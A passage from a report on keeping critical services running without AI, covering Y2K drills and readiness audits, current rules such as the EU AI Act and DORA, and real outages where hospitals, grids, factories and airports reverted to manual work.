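| Live operation | Deliver the real service using the fallback | Actual output, errors and hidden dependencies | Whether the fallback could last longer or cope with a wider failure |

NERC's review of contingency plans was at the first level, and UCI's paper drill was at the second. Both NERC drills were mainly simulations, although staff used real radios. NCH's drill fell between a tabletop exercise and a simulation.

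Simulator training is limited by how well the simulator models the plant. Nuclear power stations trained extensively for a loss of grid power in preparation for Y2K. When they later wanted to train operators for other grid faults, such as low voltage, simulator modelling was one of the main hurdles, according to a presentation published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. A simulator for practising without AI would also have to model what happens to the plant when the AI stops sending instructions.

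Testing equipment and training staff cannot replace each other. In a joint study of how utilities would restore the grid after a blackout, FERC and NERC (2016) gave separate chapters to testing equipment, checking plans and drilling staff. It usually makes sense to start with the simpler checks, such as confirming telephone numbers. Otherwise, a company may spend the first hour of a live drill looking for the right numbers.

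### What the Y2K drills left out

The drills were short. The September rehearsal and NCH's each lasted four hours, which is not long enough to exhaust staff, use up spare parts or build up much of a backlog. One hospital got a longer test by accident when its registration and billing system was down for three weeks, according to Relias Media's *Unexpected three weeks of downtime prepares hospital for Y2K problems*. Cleaners did not know which patients had left, and laboratory staff did not know where to send results.

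The electricity industry also announced both drill dates in February, so staff had plenty of warning, and on the September night utilities had people standing by at all their power plants and crucial substations. That was realistic for the rollover, whose date was known in advance, but an AI supplier could fail without warning when many of the trained staff are off duty.

The drills included several failures at once, as NCH's 54 events show, but the civilian drills mostly stayed within one industry. A hospital could simulate a power outage without learning what the electricity company would do or how long its fuel supplier would take to arrive. Gerald Poje of the US Chemical Safety Board told the February hearing that no single Y2K fault found so far could cause a catastrophic chemical accident, but that the effect of several failures together was unclear.

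More recent exercises have filled some of these gaps. NERC has run the GridEx exercise every two years since 2011, and held the eighth in November 2025. Utilities and government agencies taking part respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a senior NERC official told S&P Global that procedures practised in GridEx had helped companies keep working. That supports rehearsing for emergencies in general, but companies can take part in GridEx without running their own equipment by hand.

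Hospitals get some live practice when they take their computer systems down for maintenance and staff switch to paper. They usually schedule this for a few hours at night, so it tests the fallback when there is the least work to do.

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which kept measuring doctors' results after they stopped using AI, was close to a drill with the AI turned off. A similar before-and-after comparison would suit many services, but an infrastructure operator would also need to test the handover from AI and the backlog.

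### Designing an AI-off drill

The operator should first choose which kind of loss to rehearse, because each calls for a different setup. To rehearse a supplier's outage, engineers can block the connection to that supplier. To rehearse isolation, they need to block every outside connection, including the one staff use to log in. To rehearse an AI system becoming unreliable, they should leave it running on a simulator and give staff some wrong recommendations, to see whether anyone notices and activates the trigger.

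Telling staff to ignore the AI is a weaker test than turning it off. Suppose a bank's reviewers stop looking at the AI's verdicts, but the software still uses its scores to decide which payment appears next. The reviewers will seem to be working without AI, but their screens will go blank when it fails.

The invented bank from earlier sections could start with a partial drill. It normally has 10,000 flagged payments a day and must clear at least 3,000. For one day, it could send a random 3,000 to its 75 reviewers, through software with no connection to the AI, and leave the other 7,000 with the AI. The reviewers would face the same number of payments as in a real outage. If they cleared only 2,400, the AI could handle the remaining 600 the same day, because it can process 12,000 a day and would have room for 5,000 more.

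This would test the reviewers' speed at little risk to customers, but not how they choose which payments to handle first, since someone else would have chosen for them. The bank would eventually have to switch off the AI for all 10,000 to test that.

A drill's length should depend on the service. One full shift and a handover to the next is a reasonable minimum, since information often gets lost between shifts. The Defense Department's supply test also suggests continuing until the slowest routine transaction is complete. A service that prepares its accounts once a month may need to rehearse that task separately.

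Before the drill, the operator should measure normal performance for comparison and write down what would count as a pass. The National Guard did this for a Y2K communications test. It would succeed only if it could talk to all 54 states and territories and the District of Columbia at the same time. For an AI-off drill, the most useful measurements are likely to be:

- the time from the order to revert until the fallback produces its first result;
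- output in each hour, compared with the minimum acceptable level;
- the share of decisions or actions that are wrong;
- the size of the backlog and the time needed to clear it;
- anything that staff unexpectedly had to borrow, look up or switch back on.

Hourly figures matter because fatigue may not show in a daily total. Reviewers who clear six payments in their first hour and three in their last may not be able to keep going for two weeks.

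The bank can estimate its error rate from a sample. Suppose experienced staff recheck 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no serious mistakes. If the true rate of serious mistakes were 1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The bank could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 percent, provided the staff did not make the same mistakes when rechecking.

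The operator should announce early drills so that people can learn. Later, it could tell staff that a drill will happen sometime in the next month and let an ordinary shift handle it. It should also hold some drills jointly with other customers of the same AI supplier, or it will not find problems like the congestion in April 1999.

### Keeping the drill from causing an emergency

A live drill can itself cause a failure. GAO warned agencies to analyse the risks before testing on systems in daily use, because a test could damage the systems or their data. During the Space Command's evaluation, someone changed one system without the test director's permission, and the change contributed to a serious failure.

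The worst example is the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Staff were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. A grid controller had delayed the test for hours, which left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it. They went ahead even though the reactor's power was far below the planned level. Flaws in the reactor's design were a major cause of the explosion, but a firm rule against starting the test in the wrong conditions might have prevented it.

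An AI-off drill therefore needs conditions for starting as well as stopping. A water company might start the drill only when its tanks are full, demand is low and a second treatment works can cover any shortfall. It would end the drill if water quality approached a legal limit or the tanks fell below a set level. One person who is not running the service should have the authority to end the drill, and engineers should test the procedure for restoring the AI before they switch it off.

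A bank can calculate one of its stopping points for a drill. If it switches off the AI for all flagged payments, the backlog grows by 7,000 a day. Once the AI is back on, it can clear 2,000 old payments a day, so a bank that wants to clear the backlog within two days should stop the drill when the backlog reaches 4,000. If payments arrive and reviewers work at a steady rate around the clock, that will take about 14 hours. The bank should also keep the drill date confidential, since criminals could take advantage of the weaker fraud checks.

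The operator may need to warn other organisations. Some chemical plants were considering shutting down over the rollover, and Poje warned that if they did so without telling their electricity companies, the sudden drop in demand could cause problems on the grid.

On the day of the California exercise, a major gas line broke in the city of Orange and disrupted two hospitals' plans to take part. A real emergency should always end the drill. Every drill needs an agreed phrase that means "this is real", so that nobody thinks a genuine call for help is part of the script.

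## How readiness was audited, and what is checked today

A drill shows an operator how well its fallback works, but customers and regulators usually see only the operator's own account. For Y2K, the American and British governments both used independent verification, in which someone outside the organisation or team checks its readiness. Both governments pressed harder and earlier on repairs than on fallbacks.

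### Self-reports and outside checks in the United States

The American system began with OMB requiring large departments to report on their own progress every quarter. In March and April 1998 OMB asked another 41 organisations for information, and according to GAO, nine of them then had to report quarterly too.

Congress added public pressure. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, issued quarterly report cards that gave departments letter grades. In April 1999 the Senate's Y2K committee held a hearing on agencies that had missed OMB's 31 March deadline for repairs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1999). The grades also drew attention abroad. Hansard (1999), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that the MP Derek Wyatt asked ministers in February 1999 to grade departments and utilities in the same way.

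The grades relied on what agencies reported, so other people checked some of those claims. Each large department had an inspector general, an auditor who worked inside the department but had legal protection from its managers. The Treasury's inspector general for tax, for example, had been able to locate fewer than half of the telephone and network items that the IRS had listed. Departments also hired contractors to review plans, particularly those of the states that ran federal programmes. GAO audited both the agencies and OMB's supervision of them.

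The reviewers had trouble comparing contingency plans because OMB had not told agencies what a plan should look like. Some agencies sent a general strategy, while the Department of Education sent detailed plans for each core process and the systems behind it. GAO found that 20 of the 23 plans it analysed discussed how the agency would validate its arrangements, with methods ranging from reading the plan to running a simulation. An agency could satisfy the request by describing a test it had not yet carried out.

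### Plans lagged behind repairs

In March 1998 several agencies still intended to write contingency plans only if their repairs fell behind schedule. By June only four agencies had drafted plans for their core functions. OMB asked for submissions in stages: a list of core functions in January 1999, high-level plans by mid-June and Day One strategies by 15 October. By August every large department had sent in a high-level plan.

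These documents made the government look better prepared than it was. On 29 October, nine weeks before the rollover, GAO told Congress how much work remained on some of the most important programmes.

All 58 of the Department of Veterans Affairs' regional benefits offices had completed their plans, but only five had finished testing them. The department gave the rest until 15 November. Its hospitals had all held drills for a loss of electricity, but they had not tested what they would do without water or gas.

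Programmes that relied on the states were often further behind. By mid-September only two states had submitted suitable plans for food stamps and the Department of Agriculture's other food programmes. A contractor had reviewed Medicaid plans from 33 states and two territories, and rated 11 high risk, 11 medium and 13 low. Another contractor examined the states' plans for unemployment benefits and found that 23 complied poorly or very poorly with federal requirements and only nine complied well.

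Private companies delivering public programmes had similar problems. Medicare had received plans from 310 of its 383 managed care organisations. It judged that 69 percent of those plans needed major improvement and 13 percent were reasonable.

These reviewers used different scales, so their results cannot be combined into a single failure rate. Some of the plans also improved before January. Still, plans lagged far behind repairs. Agencies had repaired almost all their critical systems by December, but GAO's testimony contained no comparable figure for tested fallbacks. Because scores were published for repairs but not for fallbacks, managers had an obvious reason to put repairs first.

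The FBI's case shows how much requirements from a parent department mattered. The Justice Department had not explicitly required continuity plans, so the bureau started late. By August 1999 it had not defined all its core processes or worked out how to test its continuity plans.

Other faults were easy for an auditor to find because they were visible on paper. The US Agency for International Development had identified just one core process. Two IRS plans listed steps to reduce the effects of a failure without saying who would take them or by when. An operator's plan to run without AI could easily have the same gaps.

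### Britain's blue, amber and red

Britain started by mapping its essential services. The consultants Ernst & Young divided them into 25 sectors and 58 main processes, such as supplying clean water or paying welfare benefits, which included about 1,000 smaller processes. The National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999) explains how Action 2000 then based an audit programme on this map.

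For each process, a responsible body, usually a regulator or a government department, commissioned an independent assessor, who worked to common standards published by Action 2000. For example, the regulator Ofwat hired engineering consultants to assess the water companies, and official inspectorates assessed the police and fire services. The National Audit Office assessed the Met Office, the national weather service.

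The assessors' findings became a colour:

- Blue meant that the assessor had found no risk of material disruption.
- Amber meant that there was some risk, but also an agreed plan to deal with it.
- Red meant a severe risk that the organisation might not be able to correct in time.

Ofwat's engineers audited the water industry by sending out questionnaires, visiting sites, reading documents, questioning operating staff and watching tests. They also looked at contingency plans. They rated the whole industry amber in October 1998, but by June 1999 it was entirely blue. According to the UK Government, a further survey in September and a check in December confirmed the blue rating.

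Other sectors took longer. According to Crisp's *Millennium questions still unanswered*, Action 2000 announced in July 1999 that 92 percent of local authorities in England and Wales were amber and six English authorities were red. The National Health Service was 97 percent amber. By 21 October only two of the 25 sectors were still partly amber and none had any red. A month later the minister in charge, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the whole national infrastructure was blue.

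A blue rating came to cover more as the year went on. The assessors at first concentrated on an organisation's own computers and equipment, then added suppliers, changes in customer demand, continuity plans and arrangements for the holiday period. Only the ratings from October onwards covered all of these in every sector, so some organisations may have been rated blue before anyone had checked their fallback.

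The Cabinet Office monitored government departments mainly through questionnaires. In the September 1999 returns, just over half of the departments and agencies said they had a complete continuity plan. About two-thirds of the plans were untested, including many that departments had called complete. The Planning Inspectorate declared its plan for the millennium period complete even though the plan did not cover communication with the outside world.

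According to Hansard, every department and agency had a "robust and tested" plan by 25 November. If so, most had finished testing in about two months, which is possible with a fixed deadline and ministerial oversight. But Beckett was reporting on another round of questionnaires and did not describe the tests in that statement.

The UK Government later called this monitoring "powerful, if blunt". It exposed delays early, but every department had to answer the same questions, whatever its circumstances. People outside the Y2K team also carried out a separate review of each department, and in 82 percent of departments these reviewers came from outside the organisation. However, the National Audit Office found that about a tenth of these reviews took place before 1999, when departments had not yet finalised their continuity plans.

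### The argument over the ratings

Action 2000's most persistent critic was Robin Guenier, who ran a rival group called Taskforce 2000. The government withdrew its funding for Taskforce 2000 in October 1997, apparently because the group had complained about slow progress.

Guenier called the July 1999 report a "fudge", according to Tech Monitor. He argued that with five months left, an organisation rated amber was as vulnerable as one rated red, and that Action 2000 should publish more about what each company had done. When Action 2000 presented the results, its chairman, Don Cruickshank, assured the public that it was monitoring all the work closely. But Guenier told i-FM, a news service for building managers, that too many companies were assessing themselves.

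In the autumn, Action 2000 said a blue rating required comprehensive investigation and testing, and a record of the organisation's preparations and contingency plans. According to Tech Monitor, Taskforce 2000 responded that the ratings were useless because Action 2000 did all the analysis itself and did not publish the questions and answers behind them.

Part of this criticism was unfair. Regulators and outside consultants carried out the assessments, and by October Action 2000's website showed the results for individual organisations in most sectors. Nearly all the amber organisations had moved to blue by the end of October, which supported Action 2000's view of the amber rating. But Guenier was right that other people could not check the assessor's judgement from a colour alone.

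The ratings could also be too harsh. Warwick District Council was one of the six authorities rated red. According to Hansard, its MP, James Plaskitt, told the Commons that the council was fully ready and had received a red rating because the assessors' questionnaire covered its processes instead of its results. Beckett declined to say whether the council deserved a better rating. A live test would have helped to settle the question.

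Publishing names could also do harm. Eight financial firms were rated red in July, and their regulator refused to identify them because it feared major disruption. Customers might have withdrawn their money from a bank whose only fault was a late software repair. The regulator could instead act privately, by restricting a firm's new business or, in an extreme case, closing it. Outside finance, the UK Government thought the threat of publicity had worked well, because no firm wanted to be the only one in its sector that was behind.

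In December Action 2000 published figures intended to reassure the public about suppliers. Two-thirds of the very large companies it surveyed had visited their key suppliers, and only 19 percent of those had found problems that needed fixing. Chase's *We're ready for the millennium* reports that Taskforce 2000 again asked for the detailed figures. The results are less reassuring than Action 2000 suggested, because nearly one in five of the companies that visited suppliers found problems, and the third that had not visited could not know what they had missed.

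### What the American disclosure law changed

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that companies gave only the barest details about their Y2K readiness because they feared lawsuits and the loss of competitive advantage. If an American company admitted to a Y2K fault, anyone who later sued it might use the admission as evidence.

The US *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) tried to remove some of that fear. If a company labelled a written statement as a Y2K readiness disclosure, plaintiffs generally could not use it against the company to prove that its contents were true. Plaintiffs suing over a false statement had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company had known it was false, had meant to deceive or had been reckless. Courts could withdraw the protection in cases of fraud or bad faith, and the Act did not prevent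 regulators from acting.

The law also suspended antitrust rules until July 2001 for companies that worked together solely to prevent Y2K failures or share information about them. These companies still could not fix prices or organise boycotts. Federal agencies could also send special requests for information. They had to keep the answers confidential, and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit or obtain them under freedom of information law.

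The government relied heavily on this last provision. The President's Council collected its data through industry surveys, and sceptics doubted that companies would report their own problems. According to a defence of the surveys published by International Information Programs, a US government information service, companies could be frank because the law kept their answers confidential. The defence also cited outside experts' reviews of test results in most organisations, and selected government audits in industries such as electric power that had found no major discrepancies.

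The law seems to have helped companies and trade associations talk to each other, but it did less for the public. In January 1999, GAO (1999) suggested that the President's Council consider a legal duty to disclose if voluntary surveys left too many gaps. In February, four months after the law passed, the Senate committee complained that many survey results were hidden even from its own members. As late as December, *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), a study of computer systems at Cambridge University, reported "little hard data" and many organisations unwilling to share what they had learned.

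Companies were more likely to admit a weakness in private than in public, but the customers who depended on them could not prepare for a weakness they hadn't been told about. The incentive to keep quiet remained after the rollover. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem counted 32 countries that had officially reported no Y2K incidents even though reliable news services had reported many there.

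For AI, a regulator could combine the two approaches. It could keep the details of an operator's weak points confidential, which also hides them from attackers, and publish a simple rating with the date of the last successful test.

### What operators must prove today

No authority now audits AI fallbacks on the scale of the Y2K programmes. Operators instead face a mixture of advice and law, most of it written to address cyberattacks or ordinary computer failures.

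| Document | Legal force | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint principles on AI in operational technology, December 2025 | Voluntary | Recommended, with no outside inspection |
| CI Fortify, May 2026 | Voluntary | Recommended, with no required proof |
| NERC standard on losing a control centre | Binding on the main US grid operators | Once a year, for at least two hours |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties taking effect in stages | Of the AI system, mostly by its supplier |
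| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding on financial firms since 17 January 2025 | Of continuity plans, at least once a year |

None of these explicitly requires an operator to prove that its service can run without AI.

The December 2025 principles come closest, advising operators to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA and its partner agencies also advise operators to understand the AI they use, assess whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and include human oversight and fail-safes. But a water company that ignored this advice would break no law, and no inspector would check whether it had complied.

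In CI Fortify, issued in May 2026, CISA asks operators to plan for longer periods, keeping essential services running for weeks to months while isolated from outside networks and suppliers. An operator that took this seriously would have to find out which of its AI tools needed an outside connection. It might then find that it could manage with a model on its own servers, so passing an isolation test would not necessarily show that it could work without AI.

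The American electricity industry already has a binding but narrow test of reversion. NERC, which could only persuade utilities in 1999, can now enforce its reliability standards with fines. One standard requires grid operators to hold a yearly test of their plan for losing their main control centre. They must record how long the switch to the backup takes and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. However, an operator whose two centres use the same AI supplier could pass every year and still lose both if that supplier failed.

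### The European laws

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system that shuts a valve when pressure becomes dangerous would probably count, but one that forecasts demand might not, even if the control room could no longer manage without the forecast.

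Article 14 requires the AI systems it covers to be designed so that people can oversee them, disregard or override their output, and stop them safely. Article 15 requires robustness, which suppliers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A stop button is essential to reversion, but the Act does not require anyone to show what happens to the service after someone presses it. For these infrastructure uses, Article 43 also lets the supplier assess its own compliance without an outside body. This is more like the quarterly reports from American agencies than the visits by Ofwat's engineers.

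The text the EU adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which for infrastructure would end no later than 2 December 2027, so operators should confirm which date applies to them.

The invented bank's AI would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act does not include financial fraud detection in that category. The bank would still have to comply with DORA, which covers all the computer systems that financial firms rely on, whether or not those systems use AI.

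DORA has the strongest testing requirements of these laws. Article 11 requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to systems that support critical or important functions. In all but the smallest firms, independent internal auditors must review the recovery plans. Article 28 requires firms to have a sufficiently tested exit plan for each outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. Article 30 gives firms and their supervisors the right to inspect the suppliers of these services.

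A bank could satisfy much of this by switching from one AI supplier to another, which would not help if it lost both at once. A supervisor could address this without a new law by asking the bank to include the loss of all its AI in its yearly test scenarios.

European power and water companies have a looser duty. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires them to have continuity measures and procedures for assessing whether their security measures work, but it leaves most of the detail to national law. In New York, the September 2026 order requires utilities to describe how they use AI, which should at least produce a list of systems they could practice working without.

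### The evidence an auditor should ask for

Y2K auditors learned most when they inspected equipment or watched a test. An auditor of an AI fallback should also treat the written plan as a starting point and ask for evidence that would be hard to produce if the plan did not work.

| What the operator claims | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It knows where it uses AI | A list compiled by managers | The same list compared with supplier bills and network records |
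| The fallback can carry the service | A signed plan | Hourly output, errors and backlog from a recent drill, with logs showing that the AI was disconnected |
| It has enough trained staff | A headcount | The rota for a night shift of the auditor's choice, with each person's latest results from working without AI |
| The equipment works | An inventory | Staff starting the equipment while the auditor watches |
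| It knows when to revert | A written trigger | Recent measurements of the trigger, and a shift leader who can say who gives the order |
| It could last for weeks | A manager's estimate | Spare parts, relief staff and software licences that would last for the planned period |
| It has fixed earlier faults | A list of completed repairs | A second test of each fault |

The auditor should compare the drill's hourly output with the minimum acceptable level, which the operator should have set beforehand. A pass means very little if the operator chose the level after seeing the results.

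The auditor should also choose which sites to visit. Suppose a water company has 60 pumping stations and staff could not run 12 of them by hand. An auditor who picks ten at random has about a 91 percent chance of including at least one of the 12. If the company picks the ten, it can show the auditor only stations that staff can run by hand. Finding one station that fails would justify checking the rest, though it would not show how many others would fail.

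An operator that has never turned off its AI may have no drill results to show. The auditor could ask for a small test during the visit, such as an hour's work on past cases with the AI disconnected. For the invented bank, five reviewers picked from the rota should each clear about five payments in that hour if they work eight-hour days. The test would expose missing passwords or reviewers who had forgotten the procedure, though it would not prove that the bank could cope for two weeks.

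The AI system and its fallback should be rated separately. An AI system that is 99.9 percent reliable but has an untested fallback would look reassuring under a single blue rating. With separate ratings, customers could see which of the two they were relying on, and managers would have a reason to work on the weaker one.

Every rating also needs an expiry date, because systems can change after they pass. During its Y2K work, the Met Office audited later changes to systems that had already passed, in case someone reintroduced a date fault. Its final certificate also required an adequate recovery plan. The National Audit Office examined the evidence for these certificates and interviewed the staff responsible for them before giving the Met Office a blue rating.

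An AI fallback can stop working because of changes unrelated to its software. The operator should have to repeat the test after replacing its AI supplier, changing the format of its records or losing a substantial share of its trained staff. If a third of the bank's reviewers have left since the last successful drill, the auditor should count the fallback as untested.

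## What happened when services had to revert

Real computer outages are the best available test of manual fallbacks. A drill usually lasts a few hours, and someone can stop it. When criminals or a faulty software update disable a service's computers, staff may have to work without them for weeks while customers still need power, treatment or flights. The share of normal work that staff kept going in these outages varied widely, sometimes within a single company.

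### Breakers and smelters that people could work by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations were off for three hours from about 3.35 p.m., according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Operators switched to manual mode, and crews drove to the substations to close the breakers by hand.

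This restored the electricity the same day, but the companies took much longer to recover their control systems. More than two months later, workers still had to operate some breakers on site because the attackers had disabled the devices that relayed commands to those breakers. Customers had normal power, but the companies needed more people to supply it and would have been slower to deal with another fault.

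Norsk Hydro, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, lost the use of computers across its global business on 19 March 2019. Two days later, Insurance Journal (2019) reported that its Norwegian smelters were running partly by hand and that the unit that makes metal sheets was working mostly as normal. Extruded Solutions, which turns ingots into parts for carmakers and builders, was at half capacity. After a week it had reached 70 to 80 percent, according to Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*. But TWinFM reported that one part of it, Building Systems, was still producing only about 20 percent of normal output.

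Hydro says its other businesses stayed close to normal through labour-intensive workarounds and manual procedures. The difference probably came more from the information the machines needed than from the machines themselves. A factory making parts to order has to know what each customer wants, while a smelter makes much the same metal every day. Hydro estimated the first week cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner ($35 million to $41 million), mostly in Extruded Solutions. An operator with such varied businesses needs a minimum acceptable level of output for each one, because a company-wide average would hide the units that had almost stopped.

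### Hospitals on paper

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health service, shut down its network on 14 May 2021. It had more than 70,000 devices in about 4,000 places. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review for the HSE's board, describes how staff lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones at the same time. They wrote notes on paper and kept in touch by mobile phone, by fax and in person. The Stack reported that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services.

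Paper worked better for some services than for others. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but doctors could not look up a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). Blood tests took longer. Radiotherapy has no manual alternative, so treatment stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to take urgent patients.

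Paper also made it easier to leave out information, because it lacked the prompts an electronic form can give a nurse when a detail is missing. The Comptroller and Auditor General thought staff might have failed to record some information as a result. Admissions, discharges and handovers between staff all became harder.

The HSE had planned for bad weather, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorism, all of which would bring in more patients, but its plans assumed that the computers would keep working. PwC found that the HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its technical teams could not start with the most urgent ones. Doctors, nurses and midwives did not receive legal indemnity for their work during the outage until 21 May, a week after it began. An operator could prepare a restoration list and arrange indemnity in advance at little cost.

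Romania used the same kind of fallback in February 2024, when the authorities told more than 100 hospitals to disconnect from the internet. Tidy (2026), in *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper*, describes a Bucharest hospital where staff registered patients offline and asked the laboratory for results on paper. Some doctors said it helped that Romania had moved to digital systems fairly recently. El Mostrador's *Cómo un país europeo consiguió derrotar ciberataque contra sus hospitales* (2026) credits the quick response with preventing deaths, but without a comparison of death rates it is hard to tell whether patients came to harm.

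American hospitals were still reverting to paper in late 2026. In October, a hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, kept its emergency room open but sent critical patients elsewhere (DysruptionHub, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*, 2026). *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) describes a hospital that also postponed non-urgent care. Both relied on other hospitals to take patients they could not treat. Diversion is riskier for a hospital with no close equivalent, such as New Mexico's only top-level trauma centre, which also had to turn ambulances away (EMS1, *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances*, 2026).

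### What happened to patients

The most careful estimate of the harm comes from *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 attacks affecting 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used Medicare claims to compare those hospitals with others in the same state, leaving out the nearest neighbours because they might have been treating the attacked hospitals' patients.

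According to the published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent. If 3 in 100 of these patients would normally have died, about 4 in 100 died during an attack. Focusing on these patients makes the result more convincing, because a hospital that diverts ambulances may admit people who are less ill than usual.

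So hospitals kept roughly four-fifths of their normal volume, but their care became more dangerous. An operator that measured only output would have missed the added danger. Similarly, a water company running its plant by hand might maintain its supply but make more mistakes with the chemicals.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and found several ways these mistakes happened. If staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Laboratories put the wrong names or case numbers on samples. Some cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. In one study, the share of hip fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1 to 3.1 percent.

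Attacks may also harm patients at other hospitals. According to Straw and colleagues, *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found that emergency visits fell at the attacked hospitals and rose at those nearby. Straw and colleagues also cite a study of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, in which survival with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent at hospitals next to an attacked one. The true effect is very uncertain, because 4.5 percent could mean as few as one survivor among 22 patients. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals in general. Both results could be right if delays mainly harm the few patients who need treatment within minutes.

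The distance to the nearest unaffected hospital also matters. In the first week of a ransomware attack, admissions fell by 14.7 percent at rural hospitals and 16.9 percent at urban ones, according to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack*. But Straw and colleagues report that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as far away for the rural hospitals.

Some studies found little or no harm. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day during the May 2017 attack, but that activity across the health service as a whole did not change significantly. Another study, cited by Straw and colleagues, compared trauma patients in years with and without an attack and found no difference in deaths or length of stay.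 However, a yearly average could easily hide a few weeks of worse outcomes. Hospitals also tend to record harm in the same computer systems that an attack disables, so they may undercount it when it is most common.

### When many customers lose the same supplier

Late on Friday 19 September 2025, airports in several European countries lost MUSE, a Collins Aerospace system that airlines use for check-in, boarding and baggage. The cause was ransomware, according to Bloomberg's *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights* (2025). Staff checked passengers in by hand. By late Saturday morning, airlines had cancelled nearly 30 flights across Heathrow, Berlin and Brussels, according to The Nation Thailand's *European airports hit by cyberattack, delays set to continue into Sunday*.

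The airports fared very differently. Heathrow said on Sunday that "the vast majority" of its flights were operating (The Japan Times, 2025). In Brussels that day, 86 percent of flights were delayed, some by four hours, and airlines cancelled 50, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Disruption continues at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports after cyber-attack*. The Brussels airport asked airlines to cancel half of Monday's departures, which would bring the number of passengers closer to what staff could handle by hand.

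This may be partly because British Airways, Heathrow's largest airline, was running normally on a backup system, according to BBC News. If so, Heathrow had a second computer system for many of its passengers, while Brussels depended more on manual work. Brussels began installing a replacement on 29 September, after ten days in which airlines cancelled about a tenth of its flights, according to *Collins Aerospace cyberattack*, an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

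A supplier can cause the same kind of failure without an attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in less than two hours, but customers had to repair many of the computers one at a time. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports failures in nearly 1,100 online services at 759 American hospitals. Most of these services were unrelated to treating patients or could not be classified. The count does not measure how well staff managed without the services, but it shows how many hospitals could need outside help on the same morning.

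### Why some fallbacks worked better than others

The cases used different measures, so the figures in this table give only a rough comparison.

| Case | Fallback | Normal service kept | Time affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyivoblenergo, 2015 | Crews closed breakers by hand | None at 30 substations for three hours, then normal supply | Months for some remote controls |
| Hydro's smelters and sheet metal, 2019 | Manual procedures | Close to normal | Weeks |
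| Hydro's Extruded Solutions, 2019 | Manual work and gradual restarts | 50 percent after two days, 70 to 80 percent after a week | Weeks |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Paper, phones and private hospitals | No overall figure, but 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services | More than four months |
| Attacked US hospitals, 2016–2021 | Mostly paper and sending patients elsewhere | 76 to 83 percent of patient volume in the first week | Up to three weeks |
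| Brussels Airport, 2025 | Manual check-in | About 90 percent of flights, many of them late | About ten days |

Equipment that people could operate by hand made the clearest difference. Ukraine's crews could restore power quickly because the breakers still had manual controls, while Irish radiotherapy had no comparable manual fallback. But working equipment was not always enough. Straw and colleagues describe a French hospital that cancelled operations because, without its digital tracking system, staff could not confirm which instruments were sterile.

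Records were nearly as important. PwC concluded that the Irish services that still used paper records were arguably the best equipped to keep going. Other Irish clinics had lost their appointment lists and patients' contact details, so they could not tell people that their appointments were cancelled. An Israeli hospital that lost its lists treated whoever arrived, which risked missing the patients who most needed a check-up. A clinic could avoid some of these problems by printing the next few days' appointments, medicines and allergies every evening.

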